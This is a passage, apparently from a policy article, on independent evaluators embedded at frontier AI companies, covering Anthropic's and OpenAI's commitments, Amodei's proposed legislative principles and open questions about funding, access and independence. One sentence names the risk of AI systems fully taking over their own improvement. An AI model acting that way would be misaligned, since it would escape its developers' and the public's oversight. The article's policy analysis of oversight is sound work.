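A company can change its framework too, as OpenAI did when it dropped its promise of audits. But the old text remains available, so anyone can compare it with the new one. If an embedded evaluator's access shrinks gradually, with fewer meetings or slower answers to questions, outsiders may not notice unless the evaluator tells them.

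Under California law, the state's attorney general could enforce a promise to use embedded evaluators if Anthropic put it into its compliance framework, but an announcement does not create the same duty.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a fair reason to wait, because they are still learning what embedded evaluators need and might write bad terms into a formal document. But they could begin with a short commitment. Anthropic, for example, could promise in its policy that at least one independent organisation will have the same access as its risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without a veto. It has already made both promises publicly, and it revised the policy four times between April and July.

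### Amodei's proposal for a law

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced development. He called it an early outline and wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards following the principles and hoped "to formalize over time" what it was doing.

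This list includes embedded evaluators separately from testing and auditing. Anthropic had proposed in June that governments require developers to engage external evaluators. A company could meet that requirement by hiring a team for two weeks before each release. A law on embedded evaluators could require continuing access and stop a company from removing an evaluator after an unwelcome finding.

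Amodei bases his case for acting before there is a law on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose that company because of it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing more candidates. He wrote that after a few recruits told the companies they turned down why they had chosen Anthropic, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

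The events of the autumn partly support this argument. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on the day it appeared, and within ten weeks OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. But OpenAI adopted the practice only in part, giving its assessors narrower access and, in Apollo's case, only four months. Job candidates and journalists can tell much more easily whether a company has embedded evaluators than whether those evaluators can speak freely to employees, so competition puts less pressure on companies to get such details right.

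A law could set the terms for embedded evaluators, but it would have to settle questions that Anthropic's voluntary arrangements leave open. If companies choose and pay their evaluators, they may favour lenient ones. If a government chooses them, it needs officials who understand the work, and the evaluators need protection from political pressure. Lawmakers would also have to decide who resolves disputes over redactions, because an evaluator with a legal right to enter the company could still be unable to tell the public much. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.
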